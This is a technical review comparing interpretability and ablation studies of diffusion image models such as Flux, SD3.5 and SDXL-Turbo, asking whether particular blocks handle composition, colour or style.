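SDXL-Turbo's block down.2.1 and Flux's layers 12 to 18 both mainly have features for objects and settings, with some evidence for layout. They are also at similar depths. Down.2.1 runs from 20% to 34% of the way through SDXL-Turbo's transformer layers, and Flux's layers 12 to 18 fall in almost the same range. This similarity is missed if we compare only the labels, which go from colour to layout in Flux and from layout to colour in SDXL-Turbo.

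Flux's layer 6 corresponds in depth to SDXL-Turbo's down.2.0, which the SDXL-Turbo study did not examine and which may well contain edge and colour features too. The style block, up.0.1, runs from 63% to 77% of the network's depth, roughly matching layers 36 to 43 in Flux. Those are single-stream blocks, which have no published transcoders. If they fill in colour and texture, the two models may follow the same order, with an earlier stage of edges and colours that the SDXL-Turbo study did not look for.

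Matching layers by relative depth is crude because it ignores SDXL's convolutions and assumes that both networks progress at a similar rate. Some similar features also appear at different relative depths. Flux's features for noses and cat eyes at layer 12 resemble those for jaws and ears in SDXL-Turbo's up.0.0, which runs much later, between 49% and 63% depth. But Flux's layer 18 feature that traces an object's right outline resembles one in mid.0 for the left edge of the main object, and mid.0 runs immediately after down.2.1.

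The evidence suggests that Flux's double-stream layers detect different kinds of things at different depths, which is specialization in the first of the three senses described at the start, but it doesn't establish a reversal. Steering experiments could test whether the layers also have different effects on the image.

### Changing position, colour and style

Mazur and colleagues ran several steering experiments, and people labeled most of the resulting images without knowing which intervention had produced each one. All the features named below come from layers 3 to 12. The attribution graphs stop at layer 15, so no feature could have come from a later layer.

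The experiment on position used prompts such as "a red house on the left, a blue car on the right". Features for "left" and "right" appeared in the text stream around layer 7. Tracing the input to the red image feature at layer 9 gave a graph that contained the "left" features if the prompt put the red object on the left, and the "right" features if it put the object on the right.

They then amplified "right" and suppressed "left", both at strength 10, for 16 prompts with 5 random seeds each. The red object ended up in the right half of 85% of the images. Suppressing "left" alone did this in 39% of images at the same strength and in 78% at strength 30. Amplifying "left" and suppressing "right" should change nothing, because the object is already on the left, and the composition stayed the same in 97.5% of images. The usable range is narrow, since amplifying "right" and suppressing "left"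 at strength 30 made 59 of the 80 images unrecognizable.

This is good causal evidence about composition, but it comes from an early layer of the text stream. In the image stream, the researchers "did not find clearly interpretable spatial features", which is hard to reconcile with their description of layer 18 as compositional. The graphs stop at layer 15, so they could not show a layout feature at layer 18, and this may partly explain the discrepancy. The descriptions may also refer to different things, because a feature for floors and tables doesn't specify left or right. Nobody has published a steering test of the layer-18 layout features, so we don't know whether they affect where things appear in the image.

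The main colour target was the "red" feature at layer 10 of the image stream, which is active on red regions of any object. Its input comes mostly from text features for "red", for related colours such as orange, and for typically red things such as tomatoes. With the prompt "a red apple on a wooden table", suppressing the red features gave a green apple, and amplifying blue features alone had no visible effect. Doing both gave a blue apple for 60% of seeds.

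A larger experiment used 8 prompts, with 30 seeds each, for objects that Flux tends to draw red even when asked for another colour, such as a white stop sign or a blue pomegranate. According to a human annotator, 36.2% of the images had the requested colour without intervention. Suppressing the red feature and three companion features chosen from its attribution graph raised this to 82.1%, although 13.8% of the images lost the object.

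They found equivalent features in two other models and repeated the experiment on each. A vision-language model labelled these images, and the table covers only cases where it labelled the object red before the intervention. The last two columns are for the red feature together with its three companions.

| Model | Images | Requested colour, red feature alone | Requested colour, with companions | Object destroyed, with companions |
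|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 111 | 21.6% | 79.3% | 13.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 83 | 19.3% | 81.9% | 7.2% |
| SD3.5-medium | 99 | 22.2% | 65.7% | 33.3% |

In all three models, a single red feature has limited control over colour, and a small group has much more. The high rate of destroyed objects in SD3.5-medium suggests that the features chosen for that model affect more than colour.

Features affect colour even earlier in the text stream. For prompts with one red and one blue object, amplifying features for red at layer 3 turned the blue object red in 25% of images, but in 62.5% it turned the surroundings red instead. So an early colour feature can change a picture's colours without controlling which object gets them.

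The style example is an image feature at layer 11 that is active on watercolour pictures. Its graph contains no features for the objects shown. Its input comes from four components: image features at layer 10 for steam or haze and for bright mixed colours, and text features at layers 7 and 9 for light haze and pastel tones. Steering all four up strengthened the watercolour look, and steering them down weakened it, without changing the scene's content. The evidence is a set of example images, without the blind labelling or success rates available for colour and position.

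Steering changes position at layer 7, colour at layers 3 and 10, and style at layers 7 to 10, so these results do not divide the layers by property. All of these layers are in the first fifth of Flux. An early feature can affect colour because later blocks build on it, so these experiments don't show that the early layers do most of the colouring. The evidence for a style block in SDXL-Turbo includes the effects of changing a late block, but no comparable feature experiment exists for late Flux blocks.

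A test on reflections comes closer to comparing depths, because the researchers steered a similar feature in two neighbouring layers. They suppressed a reflection feature at layer 11 or layer 12 for 17 prompts with 5 seeds each. When the reflection disappeared, the reflecting surface stayed intact in 86.4% of images for layer 11 and 37.5% for layer 12. They infer that the earlier feature is closer to the concept of a reflection, while the later one is more entangled with the reflection's surroundings.

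The size of that difference is uncertain. The labels came from one annotator, who judged that suppression at layer 11 had removed the reflection in 44 of 85 images. The vision-language model's assessment put the number at only 16, with the surface intact in 68.8% of those. But suppression was cleaner at layer 11 by both assessments, so features that respond to almost the same thing can have different effects one layer apart.

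A negation experiment shows a wider gap between what a feature's top examples suggest it does and its effect on the image. A text feature at layer 10 is active on "without" in "a room without a cat" and on "empty". Amplifying it and related features raised the share of images without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%. Suppressing the text features for the cat removed it from all 80 images.

### Which layers feed layer 12

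Another way to compare layers is to count the connections in the attribution graphs that start in each layer. Mazur and colleagues did this for five image features at layer 12 in each of the three models, using several noise levels because the balance between text and image sources shifts during denoising. The figures below are for the lowest of these levels, when the picture is nearly finished, and include only connections that start from image features.

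| Model | Layers that supply most connections | Share of connections |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0–1 and 4–7 | 88% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0–1 and 4–7 | 80% |
| SD3.5-medium | 4–9 | 79% |

In schnell, layers 2 and 3 are nearly inactive, although the layers on either side of them are among the main sources. In dev, layer 3 is also nearly inactive, but layer 2 supplies 6% of the connections. Layers with the same structure can evidently contribute very unequally to a later feature. The results for the two Flux models are also closely similar, even though dev takes 50 steps and schnell takes 4.

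SD3.5-medium has only 130 connections from layer 0 and 105 from layer 1, while FLUX.1-dev has 19,821 and 61,891. Early layers have more later layers to connect to, so we would expect them to have many connections if all layers contributed equally. This makes the low counts in SD3.5-medium more surprising and the high counts in Flux somewhat less surprising.

The difference may arise because layer 12 is about halfway through SD3.5-medium's 24 blocks but less than a quarter of the way through Flux's 57. The extra image-only attention in SD3.5-medium's early layers may also transfer information that Flux's layers transfer through MLP features. The graphs would not show this transfer as a connection from an MLP feature.

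The SD3.5-medium graphs are also less reliable. The model's image transcoders had between 867 and 2,986 active features per token, several times as many as Flux's, because the sparsity penalty was not retuned for its smaller activations. When single features were removed from the original model, the median correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.57, compared with 0.64 for FLUX.1-dev. The counts also come from only five targets per model, so different targets might change the profile.

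Connection counts do not show whether layer 1 in Flux supplies colours, outlines or positions to layer 12, or whether layers 4 to 9 in SD3.5-medium have the same function as layers 4 to 7 in Flux. The researchers describe features by depth only for Flux schnell, so it is unknown whether SD3.5-medium's features also go from edges to objects to layout. SD3.5-medium would be a good model to check because its 32 transcoders cover 16 of its 24 blocks, twice the share of the network that the published descriptions span in Flux.

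## Removing or disturbing whole blocks in Flux and SD3

Experiments that remove or disturb a whole block can test the late Flux blocks that the published transcoders and autoencoders don't cover. In SD3.5, these experiments suggest that, roughly, removing early blocks changes the structure of the picture, while removing late ones mostly changes its detail and style. The evidence for Flux suggests the same pattern, but there is less of it.

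At a finer scale, different tests single out different blocks, and a block in SD3.5 doesn't affect the same attributes as the block with the same number in Flux.

### Bypassing one block at a time

In *Stable Flow*, Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024) skipped each of the 57 blocks in FLUX.1-dev, one at a time, by passing the residual stream on unchanged. They used a perceptual similarity score to compare each resulting image with the full model's image, and called a block "vital" if skipping it changed the image a lot. Ten blocks were vital: 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56.

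The researchers wanted to edit images by copying attention features from a source image into the edited one, so they needed to know which layers to copy. In a U-Net, a layer's resolution gives a hint, but they argue that a diffusion transformer "lacks a coarse-to-fine synthesis structure".

The ten vital layers are partly clustered. Six of them are in the model's first three and last four blocks, where an even spread would put about one. Layers 17 and 18 are the last two double-stream blocks. None of the 24 blocks between 28 and 53 is vital.

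The kind of damage also varies. Removing block 0 leaves only noise, removing block 18 changes the overall structure and the identity of the subject, and removing block 56 changes texture and fine detail. These examples run from coarse to fine, which is weak evidence against the claim that the model has no coarse-to-fine order. It is weak because they are only three of the ten, and because removing block 56 would probably cause local damage whatever its role, since no later attention step can spread the change to other positions.

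Some separate evidence suggests that layer 18 has information about layout. In *DiFuse*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same bypass test to shortlist layers in UniWorld-V1, a model that both interprets and generates images. They fed features from layer 18 of its image generator to the part that answers questions about pictures. After training with these features, the average spatial reasoning score rose from 71.1 to 73.7, compared with 71.9 after the same training without them. The information may have come from earlier layers, as with any reading of the residual stream.

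Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TexTailor* (earlier titled *Unraveling MMDiT Blocks*), repeated the removal test on three models and examined attributes separately, using 633 prompts about colour, shape or spatial relationships. They removed one block at a time from SD3.5-Large (38 blocks), FLUX.1-dev and Qwen Image (60 blocks). A vision-language model then answered questions about whether each picture matched its prompt.

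All three models were sensitive to removing blocks 0 to 5 and late blocks, but removing most middle blocks had little effect. Block 18 in Flux and block 35 in SD3.5-Large stood out. The researchers suggest that such blocks may mark the boundary between double-stream and single-stream blocks, or may be vital for rendering the content. The first explanation can't apply to block 35, because SD3.5-Large has no single-stream blocks.

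The score curves for colour, shape and spatial relationships rise and fall at about the same blocks. If one block were responsible for colour, removing it should lower the colour score much more than the other two. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that different blocks in these models handle different attributes.

However, the questions test only what the prompt asks for, such as whether the car is red. They could miss a block that chooses details most prompts leave open, such as the colour of the sky or the texture of a wall. The paper is also inconsistent on this point, since it later takes another experiment as a sign that blocks "do not contribute equally to different attributes".

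### Removing several blocks at once

The clearest evidence that early blocks affect overall structure and later blocks mainly affect finer details comes from work on making models smaller. *HierarchicalPrune* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied SD3.5 Large Turbo, a distilled few-step model. Removing a single block generally did more harm early in the network than late. Removing three non-consecutive blocks from layers up to 10 dramatically changed the overall structure of the images. Removing three after layer 30 had little effect on structure but still changed finer details such as style.

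This experiment shows both the kind and the amount of damage, which a similarity score alone can't do. But it is a small experiment, in which the researchers chose a few prompts at random and judged the images by eye.

It also seems to conflict with the large drop that Li and colleagues saw for block 35 of SD3.5-Large. The three late blocks may not have included block 35, or distillation may have changed how much the model depends on that block.

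The pruning method itself gives a second kind of evidence. It scores each block $i$ out of $B$ by the performance drop $\Delta P(i)$ that follows its removal, weighted by position:

$$\text{Score}(i)=-|\Delta P(i)|\,e^{(i-B)/B}.$$

The text describes this as a way to favour removing later blocks, but the published formula favours removing earlier ones. If blocks 3 and 35 of a 38-block model both cause a drop of 10, block 3 scores −4.0 and block 35 scores −9.2, so block 3 looks easier to prune. This is probably a notation error, and the results below are interpreted on the assumption that the program removed mostly late blocks, as the text describes.

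Pruning about a fifth of the model, chosen by position alone, lowered its GenEval score from 0.71 to 0.03. GenEval tests whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position, so the damage went beyond texture. The researchers then froze the earlier blocks and trained later ones to imitate the original model, after which the score returned to 0.71.

So the model as it stood needed the removed blocks, but the remaining blocks could learn to work without them. Removing three late blocks barely changed the layout, but removing more late blocks made the model nearly useless. The effects of removing single blocks evidently don't add up to the effect of removing many.

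### Why importance is not function

A bypass score measures how much the network depends on a block, but it can overstate or understate what the block does.

A block can be essential without having an identifiable role. Suppose a block adds the same large constant to the stream for every picture, making a typical vector $(100,\,3)$, and only the 3 describes the picture. The next block normalizes its input, here by dividing it by its length, and receives about $(1,\,0.03)$. Removing the first block removes the constant, so the next block receives $(0,\,1)$. The informative entry is now 33 times as large as in training, and everything downstream may fail, even though the missing block contributed no information about the picture.

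These numbers are invented, but Flux does have a few directions with very large variance, and the norm of its text stream jumps at block 18. Nobody has tested whether this is why block 18 is vital. One test would be to replace the block's update with its average over many pictures instead of removing it. If the damage disappeared, later blocks would need only the constant part of the update.

The opposite error happens when neighbouring blocks share a role. Suppose three blocks each add 4 units along a "red" direction, and later layers draw a red apple whenever the total is at least 7.

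| Blocks removed | Total for "red" | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | Red |
| Any one | 8 | Red |
| Any two | 4 | Not red |

Each of the three blocks looks irrelevant to colour when tested alone, although together they determine it. This could affect the comparison with SDXL-Turbo. The Flux blocks at the same relative depth as the style block up.0.1 are roughly 36 to 43, and none of them is vital. If they jointly control colour and texture, removing one at a time would not reveal it. Ablating up.0.1 removes ten layers together, which would expose such a shared role.

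Researchers sometimes infer a block's function from the small effect of removing it. When Li and colleagues explain which blocks a faster version of Flux can skip, they take a small effect as a sign that the block renders fine detail. A small effect is just as consistent with the block duplicating its neighbours' work or doing very little.

Better evidence would be a pair of blocks where removing one changes the layout but not the texture, and removing the other does the opposite. The SD3.5 images show the second effect, since removing late blocks changed style while mostly preserving structure. The first effect is harder to get in any network whose blocks run in sequence. When removing an early block produces a different scene, the textures change too because the scene contains different objects.

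### Muting or boosting the prompt in one block

Li and colleagues also kept each block in place but replaced the text vectors it receives with zeros. This did more damage than removing the block, especially in blocks 0 to 20, and in Flux the damage was greatest in the double-stream blocks. Zeroing the text in late blocks had little effect on how well the image matched the prompt. Qwen Image was more robust, with much damage only in its first and last few layers.

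The researchers conclude that early blocks render the core content and late blocks refine details. They may be right, but the pattern has at least two other explanations.

The text stream runs from block to block, so zeros inserted at one block would also reach later ones unless the program restores the original vectors afterwards. The method description doesn't specify whether the program does this. If it doesn't, muting block 3 removes the original text vectors from 54 of Flux's 57 blocks, while muting block 50 removes them from only seven. Early blocks would then look more important because more blocks come after them.

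Late text vectors may also hold little information that a disturbance could remove. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) measured this in multimodal diffusion transformers by comparing each text token's nearest neighbours at the input with those at a deeper layer. If two of a token's five neighbours are the same at both points, the overlap is 0.4. The overlap declines with depth, so tokens with similar meanings at the input drift apart. This agrees with the transcoder features, which mostly lose their connection to particular words by layer 18. A late block could therefore still influence what the picture shows by using information already in the image stream.

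In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues strengthened the text vectors. They first tried doubling them at one block at a time, then chose five Flux blocks (2, 7, 12, 17 and 22) and multiplied the text vectors there by 1.5. The scores below are from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that measures how well images match their prompts.

| Blocks boosted in FLUX.1-dev | Colour | Shape | Position in the picture |
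|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.491 | 0.294 |
| Five at random | 0.762 | 0.507 | 0.312 |
| The selected five | 0.780 | 0.548 | 0.328 |
| All 57 | 0.236 | 0.274 | 0.050 |

The same five blocks improve all three attributes, and also raise the texture score from 0.649 to 0.698. This again suggests that the prompt affects colour, shape and position through the same part of the network. Five random blocks achieve 63% of the gain for colour, 53% for position and 29% for shape, so the improvement depends only partly on which blocks are chosen.

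### Disturbing position information

Wei and colleagues tested whether the attention in each Flux layer finds other image tokens by their position or by their content. They generated 250 images, from 50 prompts with five seeds each, and then regenerated them with one layer altered. In that layer, they kept the position code on the queries and either removed the position code on the keys or shifted it, for example by 20 columns on a grid of 64.

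They measured the change with PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel similarity score that falls by 10 when the mean squared error grows tenfold. A low score means the image depends on the layer's position information. Layer 2 had the lowest score. Removing the position code there badly degraded the image, and shifting it produced stripes, as if only part of the canvas were available to the model. Layer 0 had the highest score, and its altered images looked almost identical to the originals. Across all 57 layers, reliance on position had no simple relation to depth.

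Layers 0 and 2 show that two layers can both be important but have different functions. Both are vital in the bypass test, but the position test separates them completely.

The interpretation of layer 0 is less certain. Wei and colleagues take a high PSNR to mean that the layer matches tokens by content, but the score would also be high if the layer's attention made hardly any difference. The bypass result shows that layer 0 as a whole is essential, but this could be due to its MLP. Skipping only the attention step in layer 0 would show whether its attention matters.

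The editing results offer some support for the classification. To add an object while keeping the rest of a picture, the researchers copied keys and values from the source image in the layers that depend most on position. To change a pose, they copied them in the layers that depend more on content. They report better edits than *Stable Flow*, which uses one set of vital layers for every task. So the layers differ in how they retrieve information, and this matters for the image, but the difference doesn't correspond to composition, detail or style.

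### Disturbing attention between text and image

*Seg4Diff*, the segmentation study that singled out layer 9 in SD3, also ran a causal test on the model. The test started from the observation that the text value vectors at layer 9 are unusually long compared with those of the image, so attention there should bring in a lot of text information. The researchers blurred the map that determines how strongly each image position attends to each word, one layer at a time. Blurring the layers that aligned words and regions well produced pictures that no longer matched the prompt, while blurring other layers made only minor differences.

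They then used the damage in reverse. At each denoising step, the model makes a normal prediction $\epsilon$ and another $\hat\epsilon$ with the blurred map, and moves away from the blurred one:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon+s\,(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon),$$

where $s$ sets the strength. Applied to the right layer, this visibly improved the images. *Seg4Diff* gives this evidence as example pictures, but it is more specific than a bypass because the rest of the layer stays intact. It suggests that layer 9 helps put the content of each word in the right place. That is a role in linking text to image, which applies equally to an object, a colour or a texture.

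The amount of attention is a less reliable guide to what a block does. In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged attention scores over ten prompts in FLUX.1-dev. In double-stream blocks, text tokens mostly attended to text and image tokens to image. Attention between text and image was more prominent in single-stream blocks. They infer that double-stream blocks process text and images separately and single-stream blocks combine them.

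In Li and colleagues' muting experiment, by contrast, losing the text did the most damage in the double-stream blocks. The two results are compatible if a small share of attention carries the decisive information. The ten-prompt study removed nothing, so it can't show which attention is necessary for the image.

Attention maps that look uninformative also don't show that a block can be safely removed. *RefAM* (2025) found diffuse attention in the early blocks of Mochi, a video generator, and leaving out the maps from the earliest 60% of blocks didn't make segmentation worse. Those maps are therefore useless for locating objects, but Mochi may still need the blocks to generate video. In SD3.5, removing the early blocks does the most damage.

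A whole block may also be too large a unit to test. Each attention layer has many heads, which compute attention separately. In *Seg4Diff*, different heads of the same layer covered different parts of an object, and only their average gave a complete outline. If heads in a layer do different things, removing the whole layer mixes their effects.

*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) traces some of the blocks' functions to particular tokens. It studies models whose text encoder, unlike those of FLUX.1 and SD3, wraps the prompt in a chat template. In these models, the first block injects the prompt's meaning into the image stream. In the second block, the template tokens, which have no content of their own, read that meaning back from the image and then maintain the object's identity. Some heads attend to the prompt without affecting the result.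 Removing them cut joint-attention computation by 20% and lowered GenEval accuracy by only 1.4 points.

The paper still reports that roles vary with depth, with early blocks determining an object's identity, middle blocks carrying it forward and late blocks refining the result. This order, found through targeted interventions, resembles the SD3.5 pruning result. But when a role stays with the same tokens through many blocks, it is hard to assign that role to any one block.

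### Damping the average signal

Only one of these experiments has linked individual blocks to attributes such as colour and texture. Kwon, Lee and Choi (*Breaking the Lock-in*, 2026) wanted SD3.5 and Flux to produce more varied pictures from one prompt. They traced the lack of variety to the average of a block's output over all image positions. In block 5 of SD3, this average made up 51.2% of the signal's energy early in denoising and was nearly identical across random seeds.

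They therefore weakened it. If $h$ is the vector at one position and $\mu$ the average over all positions, the new vector is

$$\hat h=\alpha\,\mu+(h-\mu).$$

If two positions have values of 6 and 10, their average is 8. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ changes the values to 2 and 6, which halves the average but keeps the difference between the positions at 4. The researchers apply this change after one block, during the first 15–20% of denoising.

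In SD3.5, damping almost any block changed the structure of the picture. The other changes depended on the block, according to Gemini 3 Flash, a vision-language model that scored colour, size and texture:

- Block 0 often changed the size of the subject.
- Blocks 1 to 3 mainly changed colour.
- Block 14 tended to make texture coarser.

FLUX.1-dev also showed differences between blocks, mostly in texture and colour, but at other positions in the stack.

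This is weaker evidence for a colour block than it may seem. The method changes the residual stream rather than the block's own update. Damping after block 14 therefore weakens the accumulated average of 15 blocks, so the coarser texture can't be attributed to block 14 itself. The labels also cover only three attributes, chosen in advance, and the researchers describe the block differences as a side result.

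Some caution is also needed about the mismatch with Flux, because Flux has more blocks than any version of SD3.5, so the same block number refers to a different relative depth. Comparing blocks by relative depth might show more agreement, or it might confirm that each trained model arranges these effects differently.

### Whether the tests pick out the same blocks

If Flux had a few blocks with broad and distinct roles, the same blocks should stand out in different tests. For each test, the table lists the blocks that stood out or that the researchers selected based on the results.

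| Test | Flux | SD3 or SD3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass, large change in the image | 0–2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54, 56 | Not tested |
| Removal, large drop in quality | 0–5, 18, late blocks | 0–5, 35, late blocks |
| Attention to position | 2 most, 0 least | Not tested |
| Linking words to image regions | 12, 17 | 9 |
| Boosting the text | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22 | 3, 9, 15, 21 |
| Average signal nearly identical across seeds | 19–40 | 0, 5–15 (SD3.5) |

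In both removal tests on Flux, the ends of the network matter more than most of the middle, and blocks 17 and 18 come up repeatedly. The ends may matter more because the first blocks convert noise and text into a form that the rest of the network can use, and the last blocks convert the result into a prediction. These roles would depend on position in the network and need not involve any division between composition and style.

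Some of the apparent agreement is accidental. Blocks 12 and 17 in Flux and block 9 in SD3.5 appear both in *Seg4Diff* and among the blocks where Li and colleagues boosted the text. But Li and colleagues chose every fifth block in Flux and every sixth in SD3.5 within a broad range, so these matches are weak evidence about the individual blocks.

Kwon, Lee and Choi state that their blocks largely match those identified as structurally significant in earlier work, citing Li and colleagues and *SplitFlux*, a 2025 method for separating content from style. The overlap with the blocks in the published version of *TexTailor* is modest. The two sets share one of the five Flux blocks and, if both teams used the same size of model, two of the four SD3.5 blocks.

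The results for SD3.5 and Flux therefore fit a gradual shift from structure to detail better than a set of specialized blocks. Larger groups of blocks may still specialize. None of these experiments removes about ten consecutive Flux blocks and records what kind of damage follows, which would be the closest equivalent to ablating down.2.1 or up.0.1 in SDXL-Turbo.

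## What could cause a difference: resolution, skip connections, distillation and denoising time

SDXL-Turbo differs from Flux and SD3 in several ways that could affect what each block does. Its U-Net changes the resolution of the image representation and uses skip connections, while Flux and SD3 do neither. SDXL-Turbo is also a distilled few-step model. Its sparse autoencoders were trained on a single denoising step, whereas experiments on Flux and SD3 use between one and fifty steps.

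If one of these were the whole cause of the roles in SDXL-Turbo, we would expect a particular pattern:

| Possible cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Resolution | Blocks on the same grid have the same role |
| Skip connections | A block matters less if later blocks also receive a copy of its input |
| Denoising time | Blocks differ between steps, but agree with each other within a step |
| Distillation | The parent model lacks the roles |

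The evidence contradicts the patterns that resolution, denoising time and distillation would each produce alone, so none of them can be the only cause. Nobody seems to have tested the skip connections. Denoising time still matters for the comparison with Flux, because denoising steps follow an order much like the one proposed for the SDXL-Turbo blocks, and the two orders are easy to confuse.

### Resolution

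A common view is that U-Nets owe their hierarchy to downsampling. Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht (2026) take this view in *MMDiff*, arguing that a U-Net concentrates information at specific scales, while a diffusion transformer spreads it more evenly over layers and denoising steps. *MMDiff* trains small decoders to read object outlines and depth from the activations of FLUX.1-dev.

In the prompt-swapping experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, coarse layers determined the object and fine layers the colour, which seems to support this view. But a U-Net passes through each resolution twice, once on the way down and once on the way up, so grouping layers by resolution mixes early and late ones. In SDXL-Turbo, the early block down.2.1 and the late block up.0.1 both work on a 16 × 16 grid, so comparing them separates the effect of resolution from that of order. Removing down.2.1 disrupts the composition,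 while removing up.0.1 takes away colour and texture.

The block up.0.1 can control texture even though its grid is coarse. For tiger stripes, it probably writes a code for tiger fur that later layers on larger grids turn into stripes. It probably doesn't draw the stripes itself, because each of its positions covers 32 × 32 pixels in a 512 × 512 image, which is wider than many tiger stripes.

The roles also don't seem to depend on the size of the grid. Surkov and colleagues applied their autoencoders to the full SDXL model, where the same blocks produce a 32 × 32 grid of 1,024 vectors per image instead of 256. The autoencoders still explained much of the variance, and the features had recognizable effects on the image.

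The evidence that Flux spreads information evenly is weaker than it looks. Akarken and colleagues found that features of neighbouring single-stream layers correlate strongly, and took this as a sign that information propagates gradually. But high correlation is what we would expect in any residual stream. Suppose the stream has a length of 100 and the next block adds an update of length 10 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the old and the new stream is

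$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100^2+10^2}}\approx 0.995,$$

even though the update contains nothing that was there before. Correlations between block updates would be more informative.

The main result of *MMDiff* is that combining features from four noise levels improved segmentation by up to 28.7% over features from one level, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions. This shows that different denoising steps hold complementary information. *MMDiff* also produced better segmentations than methods built on U-Nets (an overlap of 72.3%, compared with 62.6% for the best of them), but each method was scored on its own generated images, with its own decoder, so the difference may have little to do with resolution.

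SD3.5's grid never changes size, but in the pruning experiments described earlier, removing early blocks changed the structure of the picture, while removing late blocks mostly changed detail and style. A model can therefore have a rough order from structure to detail without downsampling.

Resolution could still have an indirect effect. Down.2.1 runs shortly after the U-Net shrinks the grid, and up.0.1 runs shortly before the U-Net enlarges it again, so the two blocks receive different inputs and their outputs are used for different tasks. Testing this would require training two transformers on the same data, one with a constant grid and one that shrinks and then enlarges it, and comparing their blocks at equal depth.

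### Skip connections and the weak block in the middle

The U-Net's skip connections determine which blocks information can bypass. The SDXL implementation in Hugging Face's Diffusers library, the source of the block names, stores the down path's outputs in order and passes them to the up path in reverse order. Before each transformer block in the up path, a group of convolutional layers merges the stored output with the input from the main path.

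| Block | Main path | Skip connection |
|---|---|---|
| up.0.0 | Output of the bottleneck, which contains mid.0 | Output of down.2.1 |
| up.0.1 | Output of up.0.0 | Output of down.2.0 |
| up.0.2 | Output of up.0.1 | The shrunken grid before down.2.0 |

The layer sizes are consistent with this routing. The convolutions before up.0.0 and up.0.1 each take in 1,280 + 1,280 channels, while the one before up.0.2 takes in 1,280 + 640 because the grid has only 640 channels before down.2.0.

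The output of down.2.1 reaches up.0.0 by two routes, through the bottleneck (mid.0) and through a skip connection around it. Steering a feature in down.2.1 changes what arrives by both routes. Steering a feature in mid.0 changes only what arrives through the bottleneck, so up.0.0 still receives the unchanged output of down.2.1 through the skip connection. This could explain why mid.0 has such weak effects and down.2.1 such strong ones.

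This is only a hypothesis, and up.0.0 seems to contradict it. A skip connection also bypasses up.0.0, since up.0.1 receives a copy of down.2.0's output, yet up.0.0 features have clear effects on details. The hypothesis could still hold if it matters how recent the copy is. The copy that bypasses mid.0 contains everything the network had computed just before the bottleneck. The copy that bypasses up.0.0 is older and lacks whatever down.2.1 added, which up.0.1 can get only through the main path.

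The autoencoder's poor reconstruction of mid.0 is one simpler explanation, but there are others. Steering scales with a feature's own activation, so the intervention is smaller in a block that makes small updates. Weak blocks also occur in models without long skip connections. In Flux and SD3.5, removing a single middle block usually had little effect on how well the image matched its prompt, probably in part because the residual stream already carries information past every block.

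An experiment could change down.2.1's output on only the skip connection, only the main path, or both. If changing only the skip connection's copy had nearly the same effect as changing both, up.0.0 would get most of its information about the scene through the skip connection, and mid.0's weakness would be expected. If changing only the main path had most of the effect, the hypothesis would be wrong. Resolution, denoising time and distillation could not cause either result, because they stay the same throughout the experiment.

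Even if the hypothesis is right, it explains how much a block matters but little about what the block does. The routing doesn't require down.2.1 to handle the scene and up.0.1 the colours. The skip connections may make such a split easier, because the up path can recover local information from the down path, so the middle blocks don't have to preserve it. A transformer with long skip connections and a constant grid would be a good model in which to look for such a split.

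### The order over denoising steps

Diffusion models settle the layout of an image before its texture, for a reason unrelated to their blocks. A mostly noisy input is compatible with many pictures, and a network trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting their average. Suppose two pictures of a zebra are equally likely given the noisy input. At one position, both have sky with a value of 8. At another, one has a white stripe with a value of 10 and the other has a black stripe with a value of 0. The best prediction is 8 for the sky and 5 for the stripe, so the model gets the sky right from the beginning, but the stripe stays grey until there is little enough noise to tell the two pictures apart.

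This reasoning applies to both U-Nets and transformers, and experiments on U-Nets agree with it. *ProSpect* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) found that layout forms in the early steps, then content, then material and style. Surkov and colleagues point out that this resembles their hypothesis about SDXL-Turbo, except that there the progression runs across layers within one step. They also cite *An Image is Worth Multiple Words* (Agarwal, Karanam and colleagues, 2023), which examined layers and steps together and found that some attributes often share both a layer and a range of steps. An experiment that varies only the layer or only the step can therefore attribute an effect to the wrong one.

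The most detailed study of denoising time with autoencoders is on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) recorded the updates from three blocks in and around the bottleneck at the start, middle and end of a 50-step generation. They trained a separate autoencoder for each combination of block and time.

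To find out how early the layout exists, they used features to predict where objects would appear:

1. Detection and segmentation tools label the objects in a set of generated images.
2. Each feature gets a list of the objects that its active area overlaps with, and the average word vector of their names.
3. For a new image, the features active at each position give that position a word vector.
4. Positions whose vector is close enough to that of, say, "tree" form the predicted outline of the trees.

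These predictions worked surprisingly well before the first denoising step was complete, so the activations contain the layout before it is visible in the output. During that step, the model's estimate of the final image shows nothing recognizable, as we would expect if it is an average over many pictures.

They then steered features at different times. To move apples into the bottom right quadrant, for example, they added the apple features there and subtracted them everywhere else. To change style, they added a feature at every position. Steering could change composition in the early stage. In the middle stage, composition was already final, but steering could still change style. In the last stage, it changed only small details of texture.

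Denoising time can't fully explain the differences between SDXL-Turbo's four blocks, because in one-step generation they all run at the same noise level and still have different effects. SDXL-Turbo also has to produce a sharp picture in that one step, so it can't add the zebra's stripes in a later one. If the texture depends on the layout, the layout has to form in earlier layers.

Surkov and colleagues tested their best autoencoders, trained only on one-step SDXL-Turbo, on 100 images each from four-step SDXL-Turbo and 20-step SDXL. Explained variance remained high throughout. They also compared feature activations between consecutive steps and found that the set of active features settles quickly, then changes little for most of the process.

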